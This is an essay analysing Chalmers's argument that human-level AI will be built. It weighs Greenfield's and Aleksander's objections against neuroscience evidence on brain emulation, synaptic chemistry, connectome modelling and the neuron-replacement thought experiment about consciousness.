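# Chalmers's replies to Susan Greenfield and Igor Aleksander on whether human-level AI can be built

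## Chalmers's argument that human-level AI will be built

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines far more intelligent than any human will exist within centuries unless something prevents people from building them. He took his central idea from the statistician I.J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and Chalmers calls it the "singularity". Most earlier discussion had taken place on internet forums and in popular books. Chalmers wanted to restate the case as numbered premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny.

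In 2012 the journal ran two special issues of commentary on the article. Their guest editor, the physics teacher Uziel Awret (2012), writes in *Introduction* that the plan came from a conversation with Chalmers at a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. The twenty-six commentaries included a seven-page one in the first issue by Susan Greenfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, and one in the second by Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London who had worked on AI and neural systems since the 1970s. Chalmers replied to the whole group later that year in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which devotes one paragraph to Aleksander and not much more to Greenfield. Awret (2016) later reprinted the exchange as a book, *The Singularity*.

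### The three premises

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
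2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is, roughly, something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have. Chalmers calls the opening claim the equivalence premise, because it concerns machines equivalent to us. He calls the step from AI to AI+ the extension premise and the step from AI+ to AI++ the amplification premise. He supports the extension premise by arguing that AI will come from a method that engineers can easily improve, and the amplification premise by arguing that more intelligent designers can design proportionately more intelligent systems.

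The extension and amplification premises describe what happens if a certain kind of machine exists, so someone can accept both while thinking that no such machine ever will. Of the three premises, only equivalence commits Chalmers to anything being built, and his dispute with Greenfield and Aleksander is mainly about that premise. Chalmers does mention ways to avoid relying on it. A system well below human level might be able to improve itself all the way up, and implants or other enhancements might take human brains past the present human limit. But he regards humans as the clearest case of a system able to create something more intelligent than itself, and he expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best a first stage.

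### The emulation argument

Chalmers's main support for the equivalence premise is the possibility of copying a brain's workings in an artificial system. He takes the term "emulation" from a 2008 technical report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. To emulate a system is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument has three steps and a conclusion:

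- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, we will be able to emulate it.
- (iii) Emulating it will produce AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.

Chalmers bases (i) on biology. Each organ of the body appears to be a machine, by which he means only a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to make the brain an exception. This does not imply that the brain is a computer, that it follows rules, or that its parts stay fixed. A critic who denies (i) in this sense has to hold that something outside physical law helps to drive the brain. Such a view most naturally takes the form of a strong Cartesian dualism, on which a nonphysical mind acts on the neurons. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one. He adds that the question is not entirely settled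 while we know so little about the brain.

Chalmers gives two reasons for (ii). The first is that physical processes at the smallest scale can in principle be simulated as closely as we like, and a close enough simulation of them will emulate any machine they make up. The second is that science keeps adding to our understanding of biological machines and our ability to simulate them, with no limit in sight. The first reason doesn't establish when this will happen, since a particle-by-particle simulation of a brain could be possible in principle and still be a million years away. Only the second bears on "before long", and it relies on extrapolating from past progress. This makes (ii) the step that a working neuroscientist is best placed to object to.

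The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, another of the 2012 commentators, also disputed the claim of principle, denying that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers answered that it is enough to approximate how the essential parts of the cognitive system function, to within something like the brain's own background noise. This fits the definition of emulation, which requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. So (ii) depends on there being some level of detail that is coarse enough to simulate and fine enough to preserve intelligent behaviour, rather than on perfect microphysics. Where that level lies is an empirical question.

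Step (iii) is largely a matter of definition. An emulation of a human brain, by definition, reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour. Chalmers also needs the claim that whatever reproduces those patterns is AI, so he stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence is measured by behaviour alone. The conclusion requires one more definitional link, between being able to do something and doing it. Chalmers assumes that anyone with a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use the capacity, and the phrase "absent defeaters" stands for the motivation and the circumstances.

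Critics of AI had attacked every step well before 2010, and Chalmers sorts them by the step they would block.

| Step | Denial that blocks it | Earlier critics | Chalmers's short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) The brain is a machine | Humans are more sophisticated than any machine | J.R. Lucas, arguing from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof | An AI need not be a conventional computer |
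| (ii) We will be able to emulate it | No computational machine can emulate human thought | Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose | Both allow that the brain may be mechanical, so engineers could build systems that use the same processes |
| (iii) Emulating it will produce AI | An emulation might behave like us and have no mind | John Searle, Ned Block | Only behaviour counts as intelligence here |

Awret reads Greenfield as rejecting both (i) and (ii). One of her reasons is that neurons keep changing as they adapt to new situations. Her other main doubt, that a machine would lack understanding, belongs with the denials of (iii).

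Each of these denials, if correct, would defeat the emulation argument, but none would by itself show that the equivalence premise is false, because human-level AI might be built without copying brains.

### The evolutionary argument and its demotion

In 2010 Chalmers gave a second argument for the same premise. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, humans can do it before long. He reasoned that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so designers who have both should succeed much faster. To rule out appeals to divine help or freakish luck, he specified that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

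Two objections in the 2012 commentaries made Chalmers less confident. Plotnitsky suggested that the evolution of intelligence might have needed more complexity than anyone could reproduce in the time available. Chalmers conceded that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a brain does. He replied that artificial evolution only has to resemble natural evolution in producing an intelligent system, and may take a quite different path to get there. He had no decisive argument that this would work, but said he would be surprised if it did not.

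Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the other objection, which concerns what we can learn from our own existence. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will look back and see that evolution produced intelligence, just as we do. Observers can find themselves only where observers have evolved, so the fact that intelligence evolved here is little evidence of how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom also looked for ways to rescue the evolutionary argument. One is the self-indication assumption, a principle for reasoning about one's own existence that favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, and so favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Another is the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses, which this selection effect does not explain away. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both, but concluded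 that the evolutionary argument should have a "secondary role" and that the emulation argument should be the main one, since one sound argument for the premise is enough.

That is sound logic, but it makes Chalmers's case depend heavily on whether emulation survives Greenfield's objection. In 2010, a critic who had shown that nobody will ever emulate a brain would still have had to answer the evolutionary argument. After 2012, the same critic would leave the equivalence premise resting mainly on that argument, which Chalmers himself thinks is open to real doubt. The 2010 article also discusses writing the program directly, which he thought unlikely to succeed, and machine learning as routes to AI, but it does not build a separate argument for the equivalence premise on either.

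### "Within centuries" and "absent defeaters"

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because "before long" means within centuries and "soon after", in the later premises, means within decades. Other writers had given much earlier dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. In 2010 Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though his argument does not depend on either estimate being right.

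The long time frame mainly helps Chalmers answer worries about difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that sufficiently detailed brain emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was a little sceptical of that, and in answer to Plotnitsky he offered a slower schedule. He thought that by the end of this century we will probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". He used them to show how much time the argument allows, since a critic who proves that emulation is extremely hard has still not shown that it will take more than three hundred years. The extra time does not answer someone who thinks that emulation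 is impossible, or that an emulation would not be intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was now too weak to be significant, because ordinary growth in human intelligence would eventually produce the same result. Chalmers replied that average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would fall far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. The conclusion therefore still rules out some possibilities, even with a time limit as loose as centuries.

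Chalmers defines defeaters as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Others are motivational, as when people lose interest or decide that the project is too dangerous and stop it. He thought motivational defeaters the most likely. He keeps the definition narrow because counting anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater would make his conclusion trivially true.

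A nuclear war that wrecked the world's laboratories would be a defeater. It would stop people from using their capacity to build AI, so the argument would still hold even though no AI was ever built. But if the brain were too complex ever to emulate, (ii) would be false, because people would lack the capacity itself rather than be prevented from using it.

The line is not always clear. Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources might fall on either side of it, and says that this does not matter much for his purposes. It would matter if he used this ambiguity to protect his argument, by redescribing a hopelessly complex brain as a shortage of computing power, calling the shortage a defeater, and keeping the conclusion whatever neuroscientists discover. But when Plotnitsky raised the problem of complexity, Chalmers treated it as an objection to the equivalence premise and answered it with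 his timescale of centuries. Greenfield's doubts about emulation deserve the same treatment, since they concern what people will ever be able to do.

### The complaint about non-engagement

Chalmers counted about seven of the 26 commentaries as wholeheartedly sceptical. Three of these, by Plotnitsky, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and the AI researcher Drew McDermott, addressed his arguments in detail. The other four, by Greenfield, Aleksander, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, expressed their scepticism, he wrote, "without really engaging these arguments". This was disappointing given his aim, because he had numbered the premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected.

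The charge has some basis in Greenfield's case. Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers*, aims to offer a neuroscientist's "reality checks" and organises her commentary around the three questions in the concluding section of Chalmers's article, not around his premises. According to Chalmers, she also said that he had never defined "singularity", although he had done so at the start of the article. Still, an objection can bear on a premise without citing it. Awret easily matched Greenfield's to (i) and (ii), and if neurons change in ways that no simulation can follow, then (ii) is false whether or not she mentions it.

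It is harder to tell which premise Aleksander attacks. Awret, the editor, thinks he attacks the amplification premise, by suggesting that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. Chalmers instead takes him to argue that existing AI shows human-level AI to be far off, and that designing anything more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Both had read the commentary closely, so their disagreement about which premise it attacks lends the complaint some support.

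## Greenfield's doubt that a living brain can be emulated

In his reply, Chalmers summarises Greenfield as arguing that uploading, the transfer of a particular person's brain processes to a computer, will be very difficult because neurons adapt to new situations. A faithful copy would have to include the chemical and biochemical machinery that lets them adapt. Awret reports that she also makes a larger claim, that the brain is "non-computational". In *If computers can't feel, they can't think*, an article for *The Independent*, Greenfield writes that a stumbling block for her is that computer models of the brain leave out drugs and brain chemicals.

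Other biologists share the worry. Dennis Bray, writing at Cambridge in 2011, objected in *Brain vs. Machine* to models that represent a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, with a single line of code. A real synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein. Bray said such models omit, among other things, the production and turnover of these molecules, the growth and shrinkage of synapses during learning, and the effects of hormones and blood flow. Although he doubted that anyone could copy a brain, he thought machines might match human performance in any specified intellectual task within a decade.

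### How use strengthens a synapse

The best-studied case of plasticity is long-term potentiation, in which a synapse grows stronger after its two neurons have been active together. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the sending neuron releases the transmitter glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving neuron and excites it slightly. Glutamate also binds to a second type of channel, but magnesium ions block this one unless the receiving neuron is already active. When both neurons are active, the magnesium leaves and calcium flows in. The calcium switches on enzymes that add channels of the first type to the membrane, so the next release of glutamate has a larger effect. The neuron generally has to make new proteins for the change to last more than a few hours, and the synapse may also get larger.

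A diagram showing only which neurons connect would look the same before and after this change, although the circuit now behaves differently. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) cites evidence that potentiation at one synapse also makes it easier to strengthen others within about ten micrometres, for about ten minutes.

Plasticity is a bigger obstacle to uploading than to AI. An upload has to preserve one person's memories, so somebody would have to measure the current state of an enormous number of that person's synapses. The emulation argument requires only a working human-like brain. Sandberg and Bostrom separate these two goals, and their standard for a generic human emulation doesn't require anyone's particular memories. But it does require the full human capacity to learn, so even a generic emulation needs the rules by which synapses change. Greenfield's point therefore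 also bears on step (ii) of the emulation argument, the claim that we will be able to emulate the brain before long, although Chalmers answers her in his discussion of uploading.

### Whether the brain is a machine, and whether computers can simulate it

Greenfield could be claiming that the brain is not a machine, that it is a machine no computer can simulate, or that simulating it is too hard in practice. Each claim needs different evidence, and the brain's plasticity supports only the last.

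Long-term potentiation is no evidence that the brain is more than a machine. Every step in it is a chemical reaction or a movement of ions, so it fits Chalmers's broad sense of "machine". If Greenfield rejects (i), as Awret says, she needs another argument. Chalmers finds little evidence of brain processes outside physical law. He adds that even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, there is little reason to think its role could not be emulated. He concedes that human-level AI may be impossible if nonphysical processes help to run the brain and nobody can emulate or create them.

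The word "non-computational" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the brain does not work like a digital computer, which manipulates symbols by following a stored program. That is probably true, but it would not prevent a computer from simulating the brain. Forecasters use computers to simulate hurricanes, which do not compute anything either. The stronger meaning is that the brain does something no computer can even approximate, however much time and memory it has.

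Chalmers answers the stronger claim by saying that an AI need not be a conventional computer, which is also his answer to Penrose and Bringsjord. Bringsjord had argued that humans can do things that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. If he is right, Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the natural processes responsible.

This protects the equivalence premise but weakens the argument for it. One of Chalmers's two reasons for (ii) was that physical processes can be simulated as closely as we like. If no computer can simulate some of the brain's processes, that reason no longer shows that a computer could emulate the brain. Engineers would have to identify the special process and build hardware that uses it, and nobody can say whether that would take decades or millennia. So Chalmers's answer shows that a noncomputational brain would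 not rule out AI, but it gives no reason to expect AI within centuries if the brain is noncomputational.

He doesn't need this answer unless there is good evidence for the stronger claim, and Sandberg and Bostrom find very little. They list computability among their assumptions and examine the usual reasons for doubting it. One is that brain signals vary continuously while computers use discrete numbers. But each extra bit improves a number's precision by about six decibels, and biological signals are noisy. The electrical field around neurons commonly fluctuates by millivolts, against background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one that a seven-bit number can represent. Another reason is that neurons might depend on quantum effects, but the estimates Sandberg and Bostrom cite suggest that quantum states in neurons break down about ten orders of magnitude faster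 than neurons signal, too quickly to affect what the neurons do.

Chaos is a better objection, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny errors then grow until a copy behaves differently from the original. But noise would also make two runs of the same brain diverge, and an emulation only needs to behave as the original might have behaved. Plasticity doesn't change this, because a simulator can treat the strength of a synapse as a quantity that it updates by a rule as the synapse is used.

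### What the extra chemistry would cost

Greenfield's point is strongest as a claim about practical difficulty. Chalmers accepts that a simulation must include how neurons adapt as well as their static behaviour. He replies that the extra chemistry is "a difference in degree rather than a difference in kind". He says such a simulation may be unrealistic in the near term, but sees little reason to think it will remain so for centuries.

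Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap helps gauge the difference in degree by estimating the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at successive levels of biological detail. A model of electrical activity divides the brain's neurons into about 10¹⁵ small compartments and updates each one 10,000 times a second, at about 1,000 operations per update, for a total of 10²² operations per second. A model of proteins has ten times as many compartments and tracks about a thousand proteins and smaller molecules in each, which raises the total to 10²⁶.

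Emulating a brain at the level of proteins therefore takes 10,000 times as much computing power as emulating its electrical activity, or a little over 13 doublings. The table gives the same calculation for other levels, with the years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a powerful enough computer to cost a million dollars. They extrapolated the earlier year in each pair from supercomputers and the later one from ordinary computers.

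| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Doublings beyond the electrical model | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity | 10²² | 0 | 2033–2068 |
| Small molecules used in metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10 | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 13 | 2048–2093 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 27 | 2063–2119 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 70 | 2111–2201 |

On these figures, adding proteins delays emulation by 15 to 25 years. The schedule that Chalmers gave Plotnitsky allows the first century for cells and their plasticity. The projected dates for proteins fall within that century, and even those for individual molecules fall within the second.

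Those projections assume that computers keep improving at their historical rate, which isn't a safe assumption over a century or more. But the protein model could still be feasible by 2300 even if progress slowed severely. Sandberg and Bostrom give the speed of the fastest supercomputer of May 2008 as 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. From there, the fastest machines would need about 36 doublings, or one every eight years. At the roadmap's slower historical rate, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years. The individual-molecule model is much less certain to be feasible by 2300, since it would need a doubling roughly every three years for almost three centuries.

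Chalmers's reply is strong if the problem is computing power. But the calculation assumes that researchers know how the thousand proteins in each compartment affect one another, and how much of each is present. A faster computer would not provide that information. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures "quite debatable".

It also assumes that some level of detail is enough, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a laser's light without following each atom. They cannot ignore the small scales in a turbulent fluid, because small disturbances keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like the turbulent fluid at every scale. This possibility is the best place to look for a difference in kind, and plasticity makes it worth taking seriously because it connects the scales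 in both directions. A few molecules can alter a synapse, and an animal's experience can alter which genes its neurons use.

Experts informally polled at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop generally agreed that emulation would need a level of detail between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that includes metabolism. Two participants thought that details of protein complexes might be necessary at first. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom rate short-term changes in synaptic strength as "very likely" to be needed but a minor problem, since they add only one to three variables per synapse. They rate the growth of new neurons and the remodelling of old ones as somewhat likely to be needed and moderately difficult. They had thus already planned for the kind of chemistry Greenfield demands, though the experts were guessing how much of it mattered.

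### What models of small brains can predict

Experiments on small brains can begin to replace those guesses with evidence. If chemistry matters as much as Greenfield believes, a wiring diagram alone should be a poor guide to what a brain does.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to test this on, because biologists published a nearly complete map of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded which others responded. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), which reuses the data, counts 188 head neurons and 23,264 observed pairs, about two thirds of those possible.

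Randi and colleagues measured signals that differed from those predicted by models based on the wiring. They then tested mutant worms with impaired release of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between neurons without a synapse, and found that this signalling accounted for part of the difference. Some of the signals took less than a second to pass between neurons with no direct connection.

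This is good evidence for Greenfield. In one of the simplest nervous systems known, chemistry that doesn't appear in the wiring diagram carries signals fast enough to affect moment-to-moment activity. But it doesn't show that the chemistry can't be simulated, because Randi and colleagues measured the missing signals, and a modeller can add them to a simulation.

The evidence from the fruit fly is more mixed. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to the State of Brain Emulation project's online *Research Report* (2025). *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) reported a direct test of what the wiring explains. The researchers simulated the fly's brain and nerve cord from a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse, without adjusting any part of the map to fit recorded activity. They then recorded where the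 simulation reproduced known biology and where it failed.

The simulation reproduced some of the fly's known biology. Signals passed along pathways that supplied about 2% or more of their target's input. The researchers traced the failures to two features missing from the diagram, an electrical synapse, which passes current directly between neurons, and the neurons' ongoing activity. Both support Greenfield's view that a list of connections is incomplete, though neither is the chemistry of learning that she emphasises. Both are also ordinary physical features, as Chalmers would expect.

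In other fly research, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin's *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025) compared predictions from the connectome with the measured responses of dozens of types of visual neuron. The predictions were accurate for the orientation of the patterns that a neuron responds to most strongly, but poor for the size of the area it responds to. Modellers make better predictions when they can tune the properties that the connectome leaves out. The October 2026 study cites networks that correctly predict how identified neurons respond after their connections are copied from the fly's visual system and their other settings are optimised for a task. However, good predictions from a tuned model are weaker evidence for emulation, because the tuning may compensate for missing biology without reproducing it.

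Similar caution applies to commercial announcements. Eon Systems has connected a fly-brain model to a simulated body and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Decoder reported that the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

For mammals, the evidence covers only small parts of the brain. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute describes its leading role in mapping part of a mouse's visual cortex. The data set, published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of tissue containing some 500 million synapses, and includes recordings of about 75,000 neurons from the same animal. A whole mouse brain is more than 400 times larger. Researchers can use the map to compare wiring with activity directly, but it isn't an emulation of that piece of cortex.

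*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews all this work and gives Greenfield considerable support. Inferring function from structure "remains an unsolved challenge". Most models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The electron microscopes that produce most wiring diagrams reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, so the roadmap's doublings of computing power measure progress on the easier part of the problem.

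The same review also reports progress of the kind Chalmers relies on. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Another fall of the same proportion would reduce this to about $52 billion, although human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Researchers can now record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, and at that rate of growth they would reach 86 billion in about seventy years. This is a crude extrapolation, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. Still, a delay of about seventy years would fit within Chalmers's three centuries.

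Work on the worm and the fly has not yet revealed any process that simulation cannot capture, so the current evidence supports Chalmers on whether emulation is possible in principle, but Greenfield on how much a model must contain. Chalmers's estimate of centuries remains a guess until someone finds out which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out by collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. If a worm model with only a few chemical variables per synapse could learn as a real worm does, Chalmers's "difference in degree" would look small. If models kept failing however much chemistry researchers added, there would be some reason to suspect a difference in kind.

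## Greenfield's doubt that an emulation would understand

Even if researchers overcame every difficulty with plasticity and ran a working emulation of a human brain, Greenfield would still doubt that it was intelligent. Awret reports her view that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". Chalmers groups her with the commentators who think intelligence is more than information processing, and says she fears AI will lack understanding. Neither summary gives her reasons, although the title *If computers can't feel, they can't think* also links experience to thought.

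The objection bears on step (iii) of the emulation argument, that emulating a brain will produce AI. To block that step, Greenfield needs three claims:

1. Intelligence requires understanding.
2. Understanding requires consciousness.
3. An emulation of a brain would not be conscious.

If all three claims are true, an emulation is not intelligent, however well it performs. In 2010 Chalmers avoided the objection by using a definition of intelligence on which claim 1 is false. In 2012 he was willing to grant claim 1 and said that his argument would still work. If he grants it, he has to deny claim 2 or claim 3, and he has argued at length against claim 3.

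### Intelligence as behaviour

Chalmers stipulated in 2010 that behaviour alone measures intelligence, and he counted "behavioural dispositions" as well as a system's actual physical outputs. A disposition is what a system would do in a given situation, even if that situation never arises. A machine that played back recordings of a brilliant person would fail by this measure because it would give the wrong answer to any new question.

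Chalmers chose this definition because outputs are what affect other people. If machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. This sets Greenfield's question aside without refuting her, which is legitimate as long as readers take the conclusion to be about outputs. The argument doesn't show that machines would have a deeper inner grasp of things than ours.

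The definition also covers values and wisdom at the human level, since an emulation of a wise person would give the same advice and make the same sacrifices as that person. Above the human level, Chalmers partly agrees with Greenfield. He allows that intelligence may correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom, and that correlations among humans may not hold in artificial systems. According to Awret, Chalmers also leans towards the view that values are largely independent of intelligence. On that view, a machine could be extremely intelligent and have terrible values, which is worrying but doesn't show that AI is impossible.

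### An emulated doctor

A patient has been tired and losing weight for months. Her blood pressure is low, and her skin has darkened although she has been out of the sun. An experienced doctor suspects Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol, and orders a blood test. An emulation of the doctor's brain receives the same information and orders the same test. It would drop the diagnosis in response to the same results as the doctor would, explain its reasoning to a student in much the same way, and choose its words as carefully when giving bad news.

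By the behavioural definition, the emulation is as intelligent as the doctor, and there is nothing further to settle.

If intelligence means understanding, the answer depends on what understanding is. It could be a set of abilities, such as working out how a missing hormone produces each symptom, applying that knowledge to an unfamiliar case and noticing when an explanation doesn't fit. The emulation has all of these abilities, because they all show in what it does or would do. But on Awret's account, Greenfield means something that requires consciousness. The human doctor has the experience of seeing how the symptoms fit together, and knows what it is like to be exhausted or afraid. If the emulation experiences nothing, it hasn't understood the patient in Greenfield's sense, even though it gives the patient exactly the same treatment.

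### What the 2012 reply has to assume

In a brief 2012 reply to Greenfield, Chalmers writes that nothing in his argument depends on equating intelligence with information processing, and that one can equate it with understanding instead. Emulation would then give us machines with human-level understanding. Engineers would extend the method to produce machines with greater understanding, and those machines would create others that understand still more.

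If understanding is a set of abilities, this adds little to the behavioural answer. If understanding requires consciousness, Chalmers needs the extra premise that a system which reproduces the doctor's behaviour by emulating her brain also reproduces her conscious understanding. The definition of emulation doesn't guarantee this, since consciousness isn't part of it.

The later premises of his argument also need something extra. If two machines produce identical designs and only one of them is conscious, consciousness has not made that one a better designer. So there is no direct reason for conscious understanding to grow from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers's 2010 article suggests an indirect reason, which is that a self-improving capacity, such as programming ability, can also raise other capacities correlated with it. Conscious understanding might grow this way, but he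 accepts that whether any particular capacity is correlated with a self-improving one is a substantive question.

### Replacing neurons one by one

Chalmers supports the extra premise with a thought experiment from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which he repeated in the 2010 article. Surgeons replace the doctor's neurons, one at a time, with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons would have. They also replace anything else in her brain that affects how it works. Since each new part influences its neighbours just as the old one did, the doctor's behaviour never changes. She keeps seeing patients and saying that she is conscious, even once her brain contains no living cells.

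Her consciousness might have vanished suddenly, with the replacement of a single part. If that part was large, the surgeons could rerun the experiment and replace it in ten smaller pieces, then keep dividing the crucial piece. Eventually, either the loss is spread over several pieces, so that consciousness fades after all, or it happens when one neuron or a fragment of one is replaced. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that such a small replacement could end a full human experience.

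Her consciousness might instead have faded gradually. Halfway through, perhaps, she sees only in black and white, but she still describes a patient's rash as bright red and apparently believes it looks red to her. Chalmers also finds it implausible that she would be thinking as clearly as ever while being badly wrong about her own experience.

That leaves the possibility that she stays fully conscious throughout. Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same pattern of causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of. Many properties, such as wetness, are not organizational invariants, so a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Computing is one, which is why a simulated computer really is a computer. If consciousness is too, a good enough emulation of the doctor is conscious and Greenfield's claim 3 is false.

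In 2012 Chalmers called the reasons this argument provides "nonconclusive", like our reasons for thinking that other people are conscious. The philosopher Ned Block has objected that the argument begs the question, because anyone who thinks consciousness depends on living neurons will expect it to change as the neurons disappear. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, endorses the objection and adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing.

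Block's charge is a little too strong, since Chalmers gives a reason for rejecting the fading scenario, which is how strange the doctor's error would be. But he can't use her testimony as evidence, because the design of the experiment guarantees that she will report no change, whatever happens to her experience. The argument therefore relies on our confidence that a clear-headed person could not be so mistaken, and someone with good independent evidence that consciousness is biological could reasonably give up that confidence.

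The silicon devices in the thought experiment copy every relevant part of the brain perfectly, whereas the emulation argument requires an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation that left out much of what happens inside each neuron might still diagnose Addison's disease as well as the doctor did. It would satisfy the behavioural definition, but the replacement argument would not show that it was conscious. Chalmers's reply about understanding may therefore require a more detailed emulation than his behavioural answer does, and nobody knows how much more detailed.

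### An experiment nobody can perform

Awret reports that Greenfield finds neuron substitution logical and plausible in concept but "meaningless and unhelpful" in reality. Whether this damages Chalmers's argument depends on why the experiment can't be done.

If the objection is only that surgeons lack the tools, it doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument. Isaac Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannon on a very high mountain, powerful enough that its ball would fall all the way around the Earth. Nobody could build the cannon, but the example still shows how gravity keeps the Moon in orbit. Similarly, Chalmers is asking what consciousness depends on, and the limits of neurosurgery don't affect the answer.

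The problem is more serious if the laws of nature prevent silicon from doing what neurons do. Seth argues that we can learn little about the actual world by "just imagining" something we have good reason to think those laws forbid. He cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites evidence that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so some of their signalling is part of keeping the cell alive. If substitutes can't match all this, the doctor's brain will start to work differently, and perhaps she will behave differently too. The puzzle of how her consciousness could change while everything else stays the same then doesn't arise.

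These examples pose the biggest problem for the half-replaced brain, where silicon parts have to exchange real chemicals with living ones. In a complete emulation the nitric oxide is simulated too, so tracking it is a question of how much computation it takes. But Chalmers can't skip to the complete emulation, because his argument depends on the stages in between.

Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells could be conscious. The principle is that two systems with the same organisation are equally conscious, and it doesn't specify which materials can have that organisation. So if Greenfield means that only living tissue could do what a neuron does, she can accept the principle and still deny that the emulated doctor is conscious. But she would need to show that the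 laws of nature rule out a substitute for neurons, and the examples from Cao and Seth show only that making one would be very hard.

### Seth's case for living tissue

Seth gives the most developed recent argument that the obstacle may be one of principle. He defends "biological naturalism", the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Like Chalmers, he uses the example of a simulated rainstorm. He argues that simulating a brain would be certain to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. He also doubts that brains separate software from hardware as computers do. Engineers design computers so that the same program runs on different hardware, but nobody has found a similar division in the brain, where electrical activity, chemistry and the physical growth of connections continually alter one another.

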